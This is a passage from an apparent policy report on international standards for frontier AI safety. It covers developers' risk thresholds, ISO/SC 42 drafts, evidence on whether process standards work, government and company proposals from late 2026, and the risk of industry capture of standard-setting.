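The developers also differ in how well they plan to protect a model from theft. The think tank RAND has defined five security levels, the highest meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Google DeepMind has adopted a level slightly above RAND's second for misuse risks, according to a newsletter's summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Anthropic recommends roughly the fourth level for the whole industry once models can help create new weapons, but does not promise to reach it alone.

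Anthropic made a stronger commitment in the first version of its policy, from 2023, which said it would pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 it separated its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It reasoned that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. Google DeepMind likewise says that some safeguards do much less good unless every relevant developer adopts them. Both companies would be bound by a shared standard, and their reasoning is a good argument for one.

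### Thresholds in use

Two developers, including OpenAI, approached their own thresholds in 2026. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main internal safety policy, because its Astra model was close to the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold. Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards for Astra's release in response.

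OpenAI may have had good reasons to rewrite its framework, which dated from April 2025, because it had learned a lot since then. But it is hard to hold a developer to a threshold if it revises its rules just as a model reaches that threshold. A committee standard would be much more stable, perhaps too stable. ISO reviews its standards every five years, whereas Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

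Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much can depend on the company's judgement. AI can meet it by doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, among other ways. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on "what we expect from future models", rather than what it had observed in current ones. Acting on a forecast is cautious, because the evidence for faster progress arrives late. But the company has kept some of its forecasts secret, so outsiders cannot fully check the decision.

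Outside review has helped a little here. METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model past this threshold and withholds important information, though the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one at other times.

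On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's policy requires a delay only in certain situations, such as when the company has a clear lead over competitors and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The company can also pause voluntarily, and can presumably end such a pause when it likes.

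### The Oxford comparison

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a paper led from Oxford University, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international standards on risk management. It relies mainly on ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, and also on Guide 51 and the medical device standard ISO 14971. The comparison covers six topics: the management system, risk criteria, risk identification, risk analysis, risk evaluation and risk treatment.

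The standards and developers' frameworks share a basic structure. Both assign responsibilities, call for risks to be judged against criteria and reduced, and provide for updates. The frameworks go further on matters specific to frontier AI. Some have quick tests that trigger deeper ones, while others provide for outside stress tests or channels for reporting serious incidents. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly cover such incidents.

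The standards connect the steps better than developers' frameworks do. Ziosi and colleagues found that frameworks rarely explain what a test result implies about the likelihood or severity of harm. Developers also seldom justify where they set thresholds or show how they combine several results. Even within one company, it is unclear whether the fourth level for weapons represents as much risk as the fourth level for AI research. Some frameworks use red teaming (testers deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) both to discover new risks and to check safeguards, without making clear which purpose a given exercise serves.

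The comparison covers what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Parts of it are out of date. Anthropic no longer organises its policy around the AI Safety Levels that the authors discuss, and OpenAI now says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of its four risk categories. Several authors work on standards, so they may be inclined to see standards as useful.

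One recommendation is that a future standard require developers to justify their thresholds and connect them to the likelihood and severity of harm. This would improve on current practice, but each developer would still set its own thresholds and could comply by giving a good explanation for a lax one.

### The drafts closest to frontier AI

Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a draft standard on benchmarks and red teaming for generative AI. It is meant to make test results easier to reproduce and compare. SC 42 discussed the draft at its April 2026 meeting in Singapore. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that develops AI benchmarks, is contributing to the part on what makes a benchmark useful. Two other standards in the series, on testing AI systems and on checking that they meet their specifications, cite MLCommons benchmarks as examples and have reached the publication stage.

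ISO/IEC 42119-8 was still in development in May 2026, and nothing published about it suggests that it will set a pass mark. It could supply the agreed test method that an evaluation threshold needs, but that will depend largely on whether the drafters fix details such as the number of attempts or only require testers to report what they chose.

SC 42 also has a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. This is the earliest status a project can have, used for subjects that are not ready for a formal proposal, so national bodies have not yet voted on whether to write the standard. ISO and IEC delete preliminary items that do not reach the proposal stage within three years.

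According to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), James Gealy of SaferAI, a French non-profit, edits ISO/IEC 42119-8, leads the preliminary item and co-edits JTC 21's risk management standard. Gealy is also the second author of the Oxford comparison. Having one person in these roles should help keep the texts consistent, but it also suggests that few people know both frontier AI and standards well enough to do the work.

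### Whether process standards change what companies do

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for good studies of its effects, but researchers have studied similar standards for decades. Potoski and Prakash (2005) examined about 3,700 American facilities subject to air pollution law. They found that facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, complied better with the law than they would have without certification, even though the standard sets no emission limits.

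Levine and Toffel (2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some of which adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard. Adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) found a larger effect on safety from OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work. Certified American workplaces later had about 20 percent fewer injuries and illnesses than they would have had without certification, although they had also been safer to begin with.

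None of these studies assigned certification at random, so some of the benefit may come from the kind of company that seeks it. Still, the difference between ISO 9001 and OHSAS 18001 suggests that a process standard does more for safety when safety is its main subject. A standard on frontier risks might therefore achieve more than ISO/IEC 42001, which covers every kind of AI risk. The analogy is limited, however, because a factory has minor accidents every year that show whether its new procedures work, while a developer trying to prevent an epidemic may get no such feedback until it is too late.

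Some companies adopt these standards without much change to how they work. Boiral (2007) studied nine certified organisations in Canada and found that they often followed ISO 14001 for show, to satisfy auditors, with little connection to daily work. Christmann and Taylor (2006) surveyed 170 Chinese firms certified to the ISO 9000 series and found that they followed the standard more seriously when their customers monitored them and were likely to punish lapses.

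The French manufacturer PIP had a certified quality system while it filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected the implants. Hundreds of thousands of women had the implants by the time French health inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, though they had to act on signs of trouble.

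Auditors also have a reason to be lenient when the company they check chooses and pays them, as is normal for ISO certification. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested this in an experiment with 473 polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while independent tests found that 59 percent did. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent, and these plants polluted less. The auditors were checking a numerical limit rather than a management system, so the experiment also shows that a numerical limit alone does not stop auditors from cheating.

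### Process first and numbers later

A process standard may still be a useful first step. It gives companies and regulators common terms, which makes disagreements easier to see. RAND's security levels already do this for model theft. Without them, it would be hard to tell that Anthropic's recommendation for the industry is stricter than the level Google DeepMind has adopted. To choose a threshold sensibly, a committee would need to know how models usually score and which scores were associated with real misuse, and it could learn both from records of past tests. Certification would also train auditors before governments had to rely on them.

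OpenAI already uses standards this way for computer security. It is certified to ISO 27001, the information security standard, and aligns its security programme with three related standards. For frontier safety, it says only that ISO/IEC 42001 has "informed" its approach. That may largely satisfy SB 53 on this point, but it commits the company to very little.

ISO/IEC 42001 may never include numerical thresholds. ISO 9001, first published in 1987, still sets no minimum level of quality, and ISO 14001, first published in 1996, still sets no maximum level of pollution. Their drafters wanted standards that any organisation could use, whatever it makes, and ISO/IEC 42001 follows the same model. A threshold for AI would almost certainly have to come from a separate standard or a law.

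American meat inspection is an example of a regulator adding numerical limits to a process requirement. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat plants to write and follow their own plans for preventing contamination. It also set limits for salmonella. A ground beef plant failed if more than 5 of 53 samples tested positive. The department tried to withdraw its inspectors from a Texas plant that kept failing, which would have shut it down. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the department could not do this based on the salmonella tests alone, because the bacteria might have been in the meat when the plant bought it. The department could still require plans, but it lost much of its power to enforce the limit. A regulator that adds an evaluation threshold to an AI process standard would need clear legal power to act on the score alone.

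## Who could agree on a frontier standard, and how fast

No international standard sets an evaluation threshold yet, so someone would first have to negotiate one. The fifth condition is that the states and developers that matter agree on it before the models and tests go out of date. As of late 2026, agreement looks unlikely on a shared threshold and more plausible on a shared test method. The standards committee SC 42 includes both the United States and China, but it works slowly. Neither country is among the governments that jointly called for common standards in autumn 2026.

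### Speed, legitimacy and expertise

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compares three groups of countries that could write frontier standards with the help of AI safety institutes. It rates each group on *responsiveness* (how quickly it can write and revise a text), *legitimacy* (whether many interested parties take part and the relevant countries endorse the result) and *expertise* (whether the drafters know enough to write rules that can be checked objectively).

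| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 11 original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, including the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
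| SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

These ratings are Fort's judgements, not measurements, but they show a real trade-off. A small group of like-minded countries can agree quickly partly because it leaves out the countries most likely to object. Fort suggests using several groups at once. For example, the institutes could write a text among themselves and then submit it to SC 42.

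Fort's idea of legitimacy combines broad membership with participation by the countries that host frontier developers, but a frontier AI agreement can have one without the other. SC 42 has many members, but most of them host no frontier developer. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers but exclude nearly every other country. Broad membership matters more for trade law, because of the openness test in *US–Tuna II*, while participation by the host countries matters more for the fifth condition.

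### SC 42 and its one vote per country

In August 2024, SC 42 had 39 participating members and 26 observers, according to Fort. Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia were active in it. The committee had published 31 AI standards and was working on 35 more. The best argument for using the committee is that American and Chinese experts already draft texts there under rules both countries accept.

However, those rules give no extra weight to the countries where developers work. If only the 39 participating members voted, ten votes against would stop a draft, so the United States or China would need nine allies to block a threshold. A threshold could also pass over the objections of both, becoming an international standard even though the governments responsible for most frontier models had rejected it.

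Fort rates the committee's expertise as low because its members are general standards bodies, which rely on domestic companies and other interested parties for technical knowledge. Each country has one member, so an AI safety institute can only advise that member or supply experts to a working group. The committee's knowledge of frontier AI has probably improved since 2024. A few specialists in the field are involved in its current drafts, and OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists SC 42 among the bodies the company takes part in.

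China has supported SC 42 from the start. It hosted the committee's first meeting, in Beijing in 2018, and its global AI governance plan of July 2025 backs the work of ISO, IEC and the ITU. The United States also takes part, and an American has chaired the committee. But neither government has yet had to take a position there on frontier safety, because the committee's work on it is still at the preliminary stage, before any vote.

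### The network of safety institutes

The institutes have tested frontier models, which few national standards bodies have done. They have worked together since 2024 in the network now called NAAIMES. UK AISI lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. This is almost the group that Fort considered best suited to agreeing on safety thresholds, but Germany and Italy are represented only through the EU, and Kenya has joined.

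The network has so far been only somewhat faster than ISO. Its first joint guidance appeared in July 2026, about 20 months after its first meeting, and contains no advice on which test scores should cause concern. The institutes spent much of that time on joint tests, so they might write a standard faster if they made it their main task. But they have little experience negotiating limits, and the network's new name, which refers to measurement, evaluation and science, suggests that its members don't want to negotiate them.

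Two of its most important members also have weak positions at home. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). The institute's plan of 12 October 2026, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, reflects this. It proposes working with developers on best practice that could "later inform formal technical standards", and says the institute is not trying to impose requirements. Starting with practice is sensible while the science is unsettled, but it postpones deciding what happens to a developer that ignores the advice.

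The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). The latest change probably follows President Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence". In October the State Department ordered its staff to use the term in emails, speeches, websites and official titles (DiMolfetta and Heckman, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, 2026).

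The centre's change in leadership matters more. Reuters, citing The Information, reported on 12 October that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A month later the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Other institutes can hardly build a shared test on unpublished American results, although the centre may still share some privately.

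### The proposals of late 2026

Several governments and companies called for common standards between September and December 2026.

| Date | Who | Proposal | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 September | OpenAI | Global technical standards, led by the United States | Whether any government adopts them |
| 21–22 September | 21 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory testing before release, common standards and perhaps a new international institution | Which thresholds would require states to meet |
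| 12 October | Britain's AI Security Institute | Best practice first, formal standards perhaps later | Whether developers must follow it |
| 9 November | Nine governments and nine companies | A common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks | Thresholds, deadlines and who writes the standards |
| 30 November | OpenAI | Limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities | The first limit, who checks and what follows a breach |
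| December | Microsoft | Mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release | Whether to ban the most dangerous capabilities |

OpenAI had proposed something stronger in the summer. In a Financial Times article, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a US-led forum that would set standards and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Countries outside the forum could presumably lose access. Outsiders faced a similar disadvantage under the numerical limits that spread in aviation and banking.

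Under OpenAI's September proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide "whether and how" to put them into law (OpenAI, quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). The American centre would run the work with national industry bodies and draw on institutes in ten other countries, including Germany and India but not China. The standards could cover three areas: how much of a company's AI research is automated, which automated research needs immediate human review, and how to classify and report incidents.

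Under this plan, the United States, China and every other country could accept the same document without any duty to follow it. But on 9 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs had called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The company also wanted governments to agree on when development should slow down or stop. OpenAI can consistently support both binding national laws and optional international standards, but whether a requirement spreads would then depend on each legislature.

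The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement by governments, appeared on 21 September with signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day. The signatories asked companies for safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

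France, Japan and Britain did join the Paris Declaration seven weeks later. Its signatories committed to a common framework for frontier models, supported by "common technical standards" that keep pace with the technology, and agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) sets no threshold or deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Google, Meta and xAI did not, nor did any Chinese company or the American and Chinese governments.

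The declaration could still help, since some important developers have now promised governments that they will work on the same methods. But signing an agreement to build a framework is much easier than agreeing on the framework itself, and the 18 signatories may have very different ideas of what it should be.

Of these proposals, OpenAI's from November, *People must remain in control of the future*, comes closest to an evaluation threshold. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want the leading developers to agree on capability limits and to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. They say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen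 to a company that broke the rules.

They suggest measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure about what comes next as if it had to choose between eight equally likely options, so lower scores are better. The formula is:

perplexity = e^(total prediction error / number of tokens)

The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 500, but one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200. The first has a perplexity of e^(500/250) ≈ 7.4 and the second e^(500/200) ≈ 12.2. Developers could solve this by dividing the error by the number of characters, which is the same for every model. They would also need a passage that none of the models had seen in training.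 Perplexity might then be a good general measure of capability, but a limit on it would be a poor test of whether a particular model can help someone make a virus.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for government testing of the most advanced models before release, "mandatory under the rule of law". Microsoft also wants compatible specifications for evaluations, so that countries can recognise one another's assessments where their requirements and methods are equivalent. This resembles the system for cars under the 1958 Agreement, but countries have not yet agreed on the tests for AI models.

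### Washington and Beijing

An agreement between the United States and China would need the fewest signatures. Almost all the leading developers work in one of the two countries, so a limit that both enforced would cover most frontier models without any other country's consent. It would also weaken the usual argument against acting alone, which is that competitors in the other country will carry on.

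The deal between the United States and Britain that led to the Basel capital ratio is a precedent for one between the United States and China. But American and British banks needed access to each other's markets, so each government had something to withhold. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep their services out of China. Chinese developers would lose some foreign customers if the United States shut them out, but they have a huge market at home.

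US and Chinese officials discussed AI safety in Geneva in May 2024, and that November, presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That commitment has no test or threshold, and neither side had to show the other how its systems work to make it. The White House was due to host Xi again on 24 September 2026, according to Constantin. Neither government signed the Paris Declaration six weeks later.

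The Trump administration has been hostile to global rules. In September 2025, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In its July 2025 AI plan, the administration also called for countering Chinese influence in standards bodies. OpenAI's proposal for an American-led standard that each country may ignore fits these positions better than a limit negotiated with China would. The administration could change its mind, and Kratsios now helps run the American centre that would do much of the technical work.

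China prefers institutions with broad membership. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. China is also further ahead in setting required test scores for AI than outsiders often assume. Fort mentioned a Chinese draft standard on tests that a generative model must pass before its provider can register it. Those tests are now in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. Testers ask a model at least 1,000 questions meant to draw out prohibited content, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions in a set it should refuse and no more than 5 percent in a set it should answer.

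Western frontier rules lack numerical pass marks like these. But the standard deals mainly with what a model says, including political content the government forbids, rather than what it could help an expert do. China's work on frontier risks is less precise. A national standards committee published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025, which covers loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons but sets no pass marks. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, had published a more detailed framework that July, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that models must not cross.

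China also has a counterpart to the safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which several Chinese institutions launched in February 2025. Fort knew of it only as a rumour in 2024. The association is not a member of NAAIMES, but it gives foreign institutes a Chinese body to talk to.

A narrow agreement is more likely than a full standard. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested one at the UN Security Council on 23 September. He argued that all countries could agree to prohibit using AI to develop biological weapons, and could separately build systems to evaluate models and verify compliance. Fort likewise thinks incident response is a better subject for an agreement between the United States and China than thresholds. Each government could agree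 to warn the other about an AI system that had escaped control, and neither would have to reveal how capable its best models were.

### One large market instead of a new standard

Governments might not need to agree on a standard for it to spread. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term *Brussels effect* in 2012 for the way EU rules spread when companies apply them worldwide. According to Bradford, this happens when the market is too large to give up, its regulators are capable, its rules are strict, companies cannot escape the rules by moving elsewhere, and making one version of a product is cheaper than making several. Other governments sometimes copy the rules too, partly because their own companies already follow them.

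Frontier AI seems well suited to this. A handful of companies build the models, the EU has about 450 million people, and the AI Act covers any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. But the last of Bradford's conditions holds for only some duties. When a developer tests a model for the EU, it has also tested the model it sells in Brazil, and anyone in the world can read a safety framework published for California. A developer required to add a filter, though, can apply it only to users in Europe, or release the model there later or not at all.

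Companies have responded to other digital rules in all of these ways. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to consumers worldwide. Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, which put them outside the law's scope. Apple adopted the EU's common charging port for iPhones everywhere in 2023, because making two versions of the hardware would have been awkward. But it allowed rival app stores only where the law required them, a limit it could set in software.

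The record on AI models is also mixed. In 2024 Meta withheld its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. The Llama 3.2 licence denied companies based in the EU the rights to those models. The dispute was mainly over privacy and training data, but it shows that a large developer may withhold some models from Europe rather than change them.

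Developers have generally used one frontier safety policy for all markets. OpenAI wrote a single Frontier Governance Framework for both the EU code and California's SB 53, and Anthropic's thresholds apply to a model wherever it is used. This is consistent with one market's rules reaching everyone. However, Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, before either set of rules existed, so the EU and California may largely have written down what some companies were already doing. At the Seoul summit in May 2024 and soon afterwards, 20 companies worldwide promised to publish frameworks, but METR lists only twelve that did.

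California has an advantage over the EU because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters there, so it can regulate them as local companies whether or not they want to sell in the state. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect the way California implements SB 53 to affect AI governance around the world. Other American states could strengthen this effect. Lehane describes a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar safeguards that Congress later turns into national law, and names California, New York and Illinois among the states whose legislation OpenAI has supported.

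The market route is the fastest of the four because it needs neither a committee vote nor a treaty. It is weakest against developers that don't need the market in question. A Chinese company with enough customers at home can ignore California's rules. A developer can also publish a model's weights online, where people in Europe can download them even if it offers no service there. Companies can also spread only the rules they are given, and neither the EU code nor SB 53 sets a score. The market route therefore currently spreads a duty to have thresholds, but no standard for where to set them.

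### Standards that keep up with models

In 2025 METR estimated that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Recent progress had been faster. Even at the slower rate, models change a great deal in the time a committee takes to write a standard.

| Process | Time | Growth in task length over that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
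| ISO fast-track vote and publication, with no technical changes | 18 weeks | 1.5 times |
| First joint guidance from the institutes' network | 20 months | 7 times |
| Average ISO standard in information technology | 2.3 years | 15 times |
| Normal interval between ISO reviews | 5 years | 380 times |

Nobody knows whether the trend will continue for five years, so the last figure is more a warning about five-year reviews than a forecast. Some parts of a standard also age faster than others. In the invented virology example, the threshold is 40 because that is the specialists' average score, which will not rise much in two years. The threshold can therefore stay the same even if every new model passes it, and the duty to install filters would then apply to all of them. Other parts age much sooner. The questions may leak, the recommended way of drawing out a model's abilities may become outdated,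 and attackers may learn to get round the filters. JTC 21's experience suggests that even a standard on familiar subjects can take longer than the ISO average.

ISO and IEC already have faster procedures. Under the *fast track*, a national body on the committee can submit a finished standard from elsewhere directly to the enquiry vote. Britain's national body could, for example, submit a test method that the safety institutes had written. The ballot takes 12 weeks and, if the text passes without technical changes, publication takes up to six more, for a total of at most 18 weeks.

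The fast track skips the drafting stage, but countries can still disagree about the text. In December 2006 the standards organisation Ecma submitted a specification of about 6,000 pages for Office Open XML, the file format of Microsoft Office. Only 17 of the 32 P-members that voted were in favour, and 18 of all 69 votes were against, so it failed both parts of the double majority. After a meeting to resolve thousands of comments, enough countries changed their votes for it to pass in March 2008. Four national bodies appealed without success, and ISO and IEC published the standard that November, 23 months after Ecma submitted it. A threshold that could keep a company's best model off the market might be just as contentious. The fast track would suit a short test method that laboratories in several countries had already used.

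Another remedy is to publish something less than a full International Standard. Besides a Technical Specification, a committee can issue a Publicly Available Specification, which needs only a simple majority of the committee's participating members. ISO can also hold an open workshop outside the committees and publish the result, often within a year. These documents are easier to agree on and replace, but they carry less weight, and CEN and CENELEC members don't have to adopt them.

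A third approach is to keep the parts that change quickly in a separate annex or list. ISO does this with country codes. A small maintenance agency updates them without a vote of all the members, and South Sudan got its code, SS, in August 2011, a month after independence. But few people have a financial interest in which code a country gets, so the example is weak evidence of how such an agency would handle a disputed AI test.

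Anti-doping rules are a better comparison, because athletes can lose their careers over them. The World Anti-Doping Agency revises its list of banned substances at least once a year. The list is an annex to a UNESCO treaty. A change takes effect for the treaty's parties 45 days after they are notified, unless two-thirds of them object. A country that objects can opt out. Governments accepted this system because new drugs appear faster than diplomats can renegotiate a treaty.

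A frontier standard could divide the work in a similar way. SC 42 would agree on the duties, the type of test and the threshold, and a group of institutes would replace the questions and update the method every few months. The institutes would have to show that the new questions were as hard as the old ones, since easier questions would make the threshold stricter without a vote and harder ones would relax it. China would also have to accept a test run by a network it does not belong to, with questions it might not be allowed to see. That problem would be solved if China's own association joined the institutes and the United States agreed to share the questions with it.

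## How industry influence can change a standard's content

The sixth condition is that drafting leaves a standard with meaningful requirements. In other fields, companies have shaped standards in their own favour, sometimes for decades. People from companies and consultancies hold many of the seats on JTC 21, the European AI standards committee, but nobody has publicly shown that they weakened a particular clause.

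### Expertise, bargaining and capture

Suppose a committee is drafting the invented virology threshold, which requires filters once a model answers 40 questions correctly. An engineer from a large developer points out that the answer key is wrong on two questions, and the committee corrects it. The engineer's expertise benefits everyone.

Later the engineer asks for a threshold of 45, saying that filters get in the way of legitimate scientists. This is open bargaining, because the others know what the company wants and can argue back.

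Finally, the engineer proposes allowing only one attempt per question to keep the test simple, without mentioning that the company's model scores 35 with one attempt and 55 with five. If the committee agrees, the model won't need the filters, and nobody else in the room will know why. *Capture* occurs when companies keep getting their way like this.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Carpenter and Moss, defines capture as regulation that an industry repeatedly and deliberately turns away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove capture, one has to show what the public interest required, that the rule moved away from it, and that the industry intended and caused the shift, none of which a list of committee members can show.

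Capture can also make a standard too strict. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. OpenAI could easily afford a test that costs $5 million to run, but the expense might keep a start-up out of the market.

### How companies gain influence

Taking part in a standards committee requires membership fees, travel and months of staff time, which large companies can afford in several countries at once. A former consumer representative explains in *Bias baked in* (2025) that a company with branches across the EU can join the national standards body in each of those countries. The investigation was published by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

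Companies can also influence a standard by recruiting people to vote on it. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was due to vote on whether its National Electrical Code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. A technical panel had approved the proposal. Makers of steel conduit spent more than $100,000 recruiting 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and it failed by 394 votes to 390. The association concluded that the steel makers had got around its rules without breaking them. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the US Supreme Court ruled that this kind of campaign was not immune from antitrust law.

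The people who write a standard's first draft decide what the other participants debate. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies offer their internal policies as starting material. A company has less to change if the standard stays close to its own policy. Editors also propose how to answer comments on a draft, and there can be many. EN 18286, the quality management standard, attracted 1,288, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes with JTC 21's inclusiveness group.

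Committee leaders can also interpret a standard in their employer's favour. In 1971 the vice-chair of an American committee on boiler safety worked for the leading maker of a device that shuts off a boiler when its water runs low. A smaller company, Hydrolevel, had begun selling a rival device. The vice-chair helped write a letter asking whether a device like Hydrolevel's met the safety code, and the committee's chair drafted a reply that made Hydrolevel's product look unsafe. The vice-chair's company then used the reply to discourage customers from buying it. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the committee's parent body, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, liable under antitrust law.

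Consultants make industry influence harder to see. At JTC 21 meetings, participants hear a speaker's name and country, but consultants do not have to say publicly who pays them. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory of seeing people from seven countries support the same view, then learning that they had the same line manager. Outsiders cannot check this account, but something similar has happened elsewhere. In 2006 the IEEE, an engineering association that writes standards, suspended its mobile broadband committee after complaints about undisclosed consultants, citing a lack of transparency and possible dominance. The next year it gave each company on that committee one vote.

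A company that wants no standard can try to prevent agreement. In another IEEE committee, two groups of companies fought for about three years over a standard for short-range radio. A proposal needed 75 percent of the votes, so each group could block the other's, and the committee gave up in January 2006. An AI developer that did not want an evaluation threshold would benefit from a similar deadlock.

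Companies can also accept a standard but weaken its requirements. In ISO texts, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so changing one word can make a requirement optional. ISO 26000, on social responsibility, contains only guidance, and organisations cannot be certified to it. ISO decided this before drafting began, and business groups had opposed a certifiable standard. Another way to weaken a standard is to keep "shall" but let each company choose its own target, as AI developers already do with their thresholds.

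The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models became softer in at least one respect. Its December 2024 draft required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the March 2025 draft made this optional. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reported that the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl said large technology companies had lobbied to weaken the code. The drafts alone don't show whether lobbying caused this change, since the independent experts who wrote the code may have had their own reasons for it.

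### The ISO test for cigarette tar

The tobacco industry's influence on ISO is unusually well documented because lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of internal papers. In ISO's test for tar, a machine takes a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until the cigarette burns down to a set length. A pad collects the particles in the smoke, and the laboratory weighs them and subtracts the water and nicotine to get the amount of tar.

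Chemists at the American Tobacco Company described these puff settings in 1936. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted them for its own tests in 1967, and ISO later did the same. Bialous and Yach (2001) studied the industry's internal documents and found that CORESTA, a research association of tobacco companies, had done much of the technical work behind ISO's standards. Company employees also sat on the national delegations that approved them.

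The test gives low readings for cigarettes with *filter ventilation*, tiny holes around the filter that let in air and dilute the smoke. The machine leaves the holes open, but smokers often cover some of them with their lips or fingers. They also take bigger and more frequent puffs when a cigarette gives them too little nicotine.

Suppose 60 percent of each puff enters through the holes. Of the machine's 35 millilitres, only 14 then pass through the burning tobacco:

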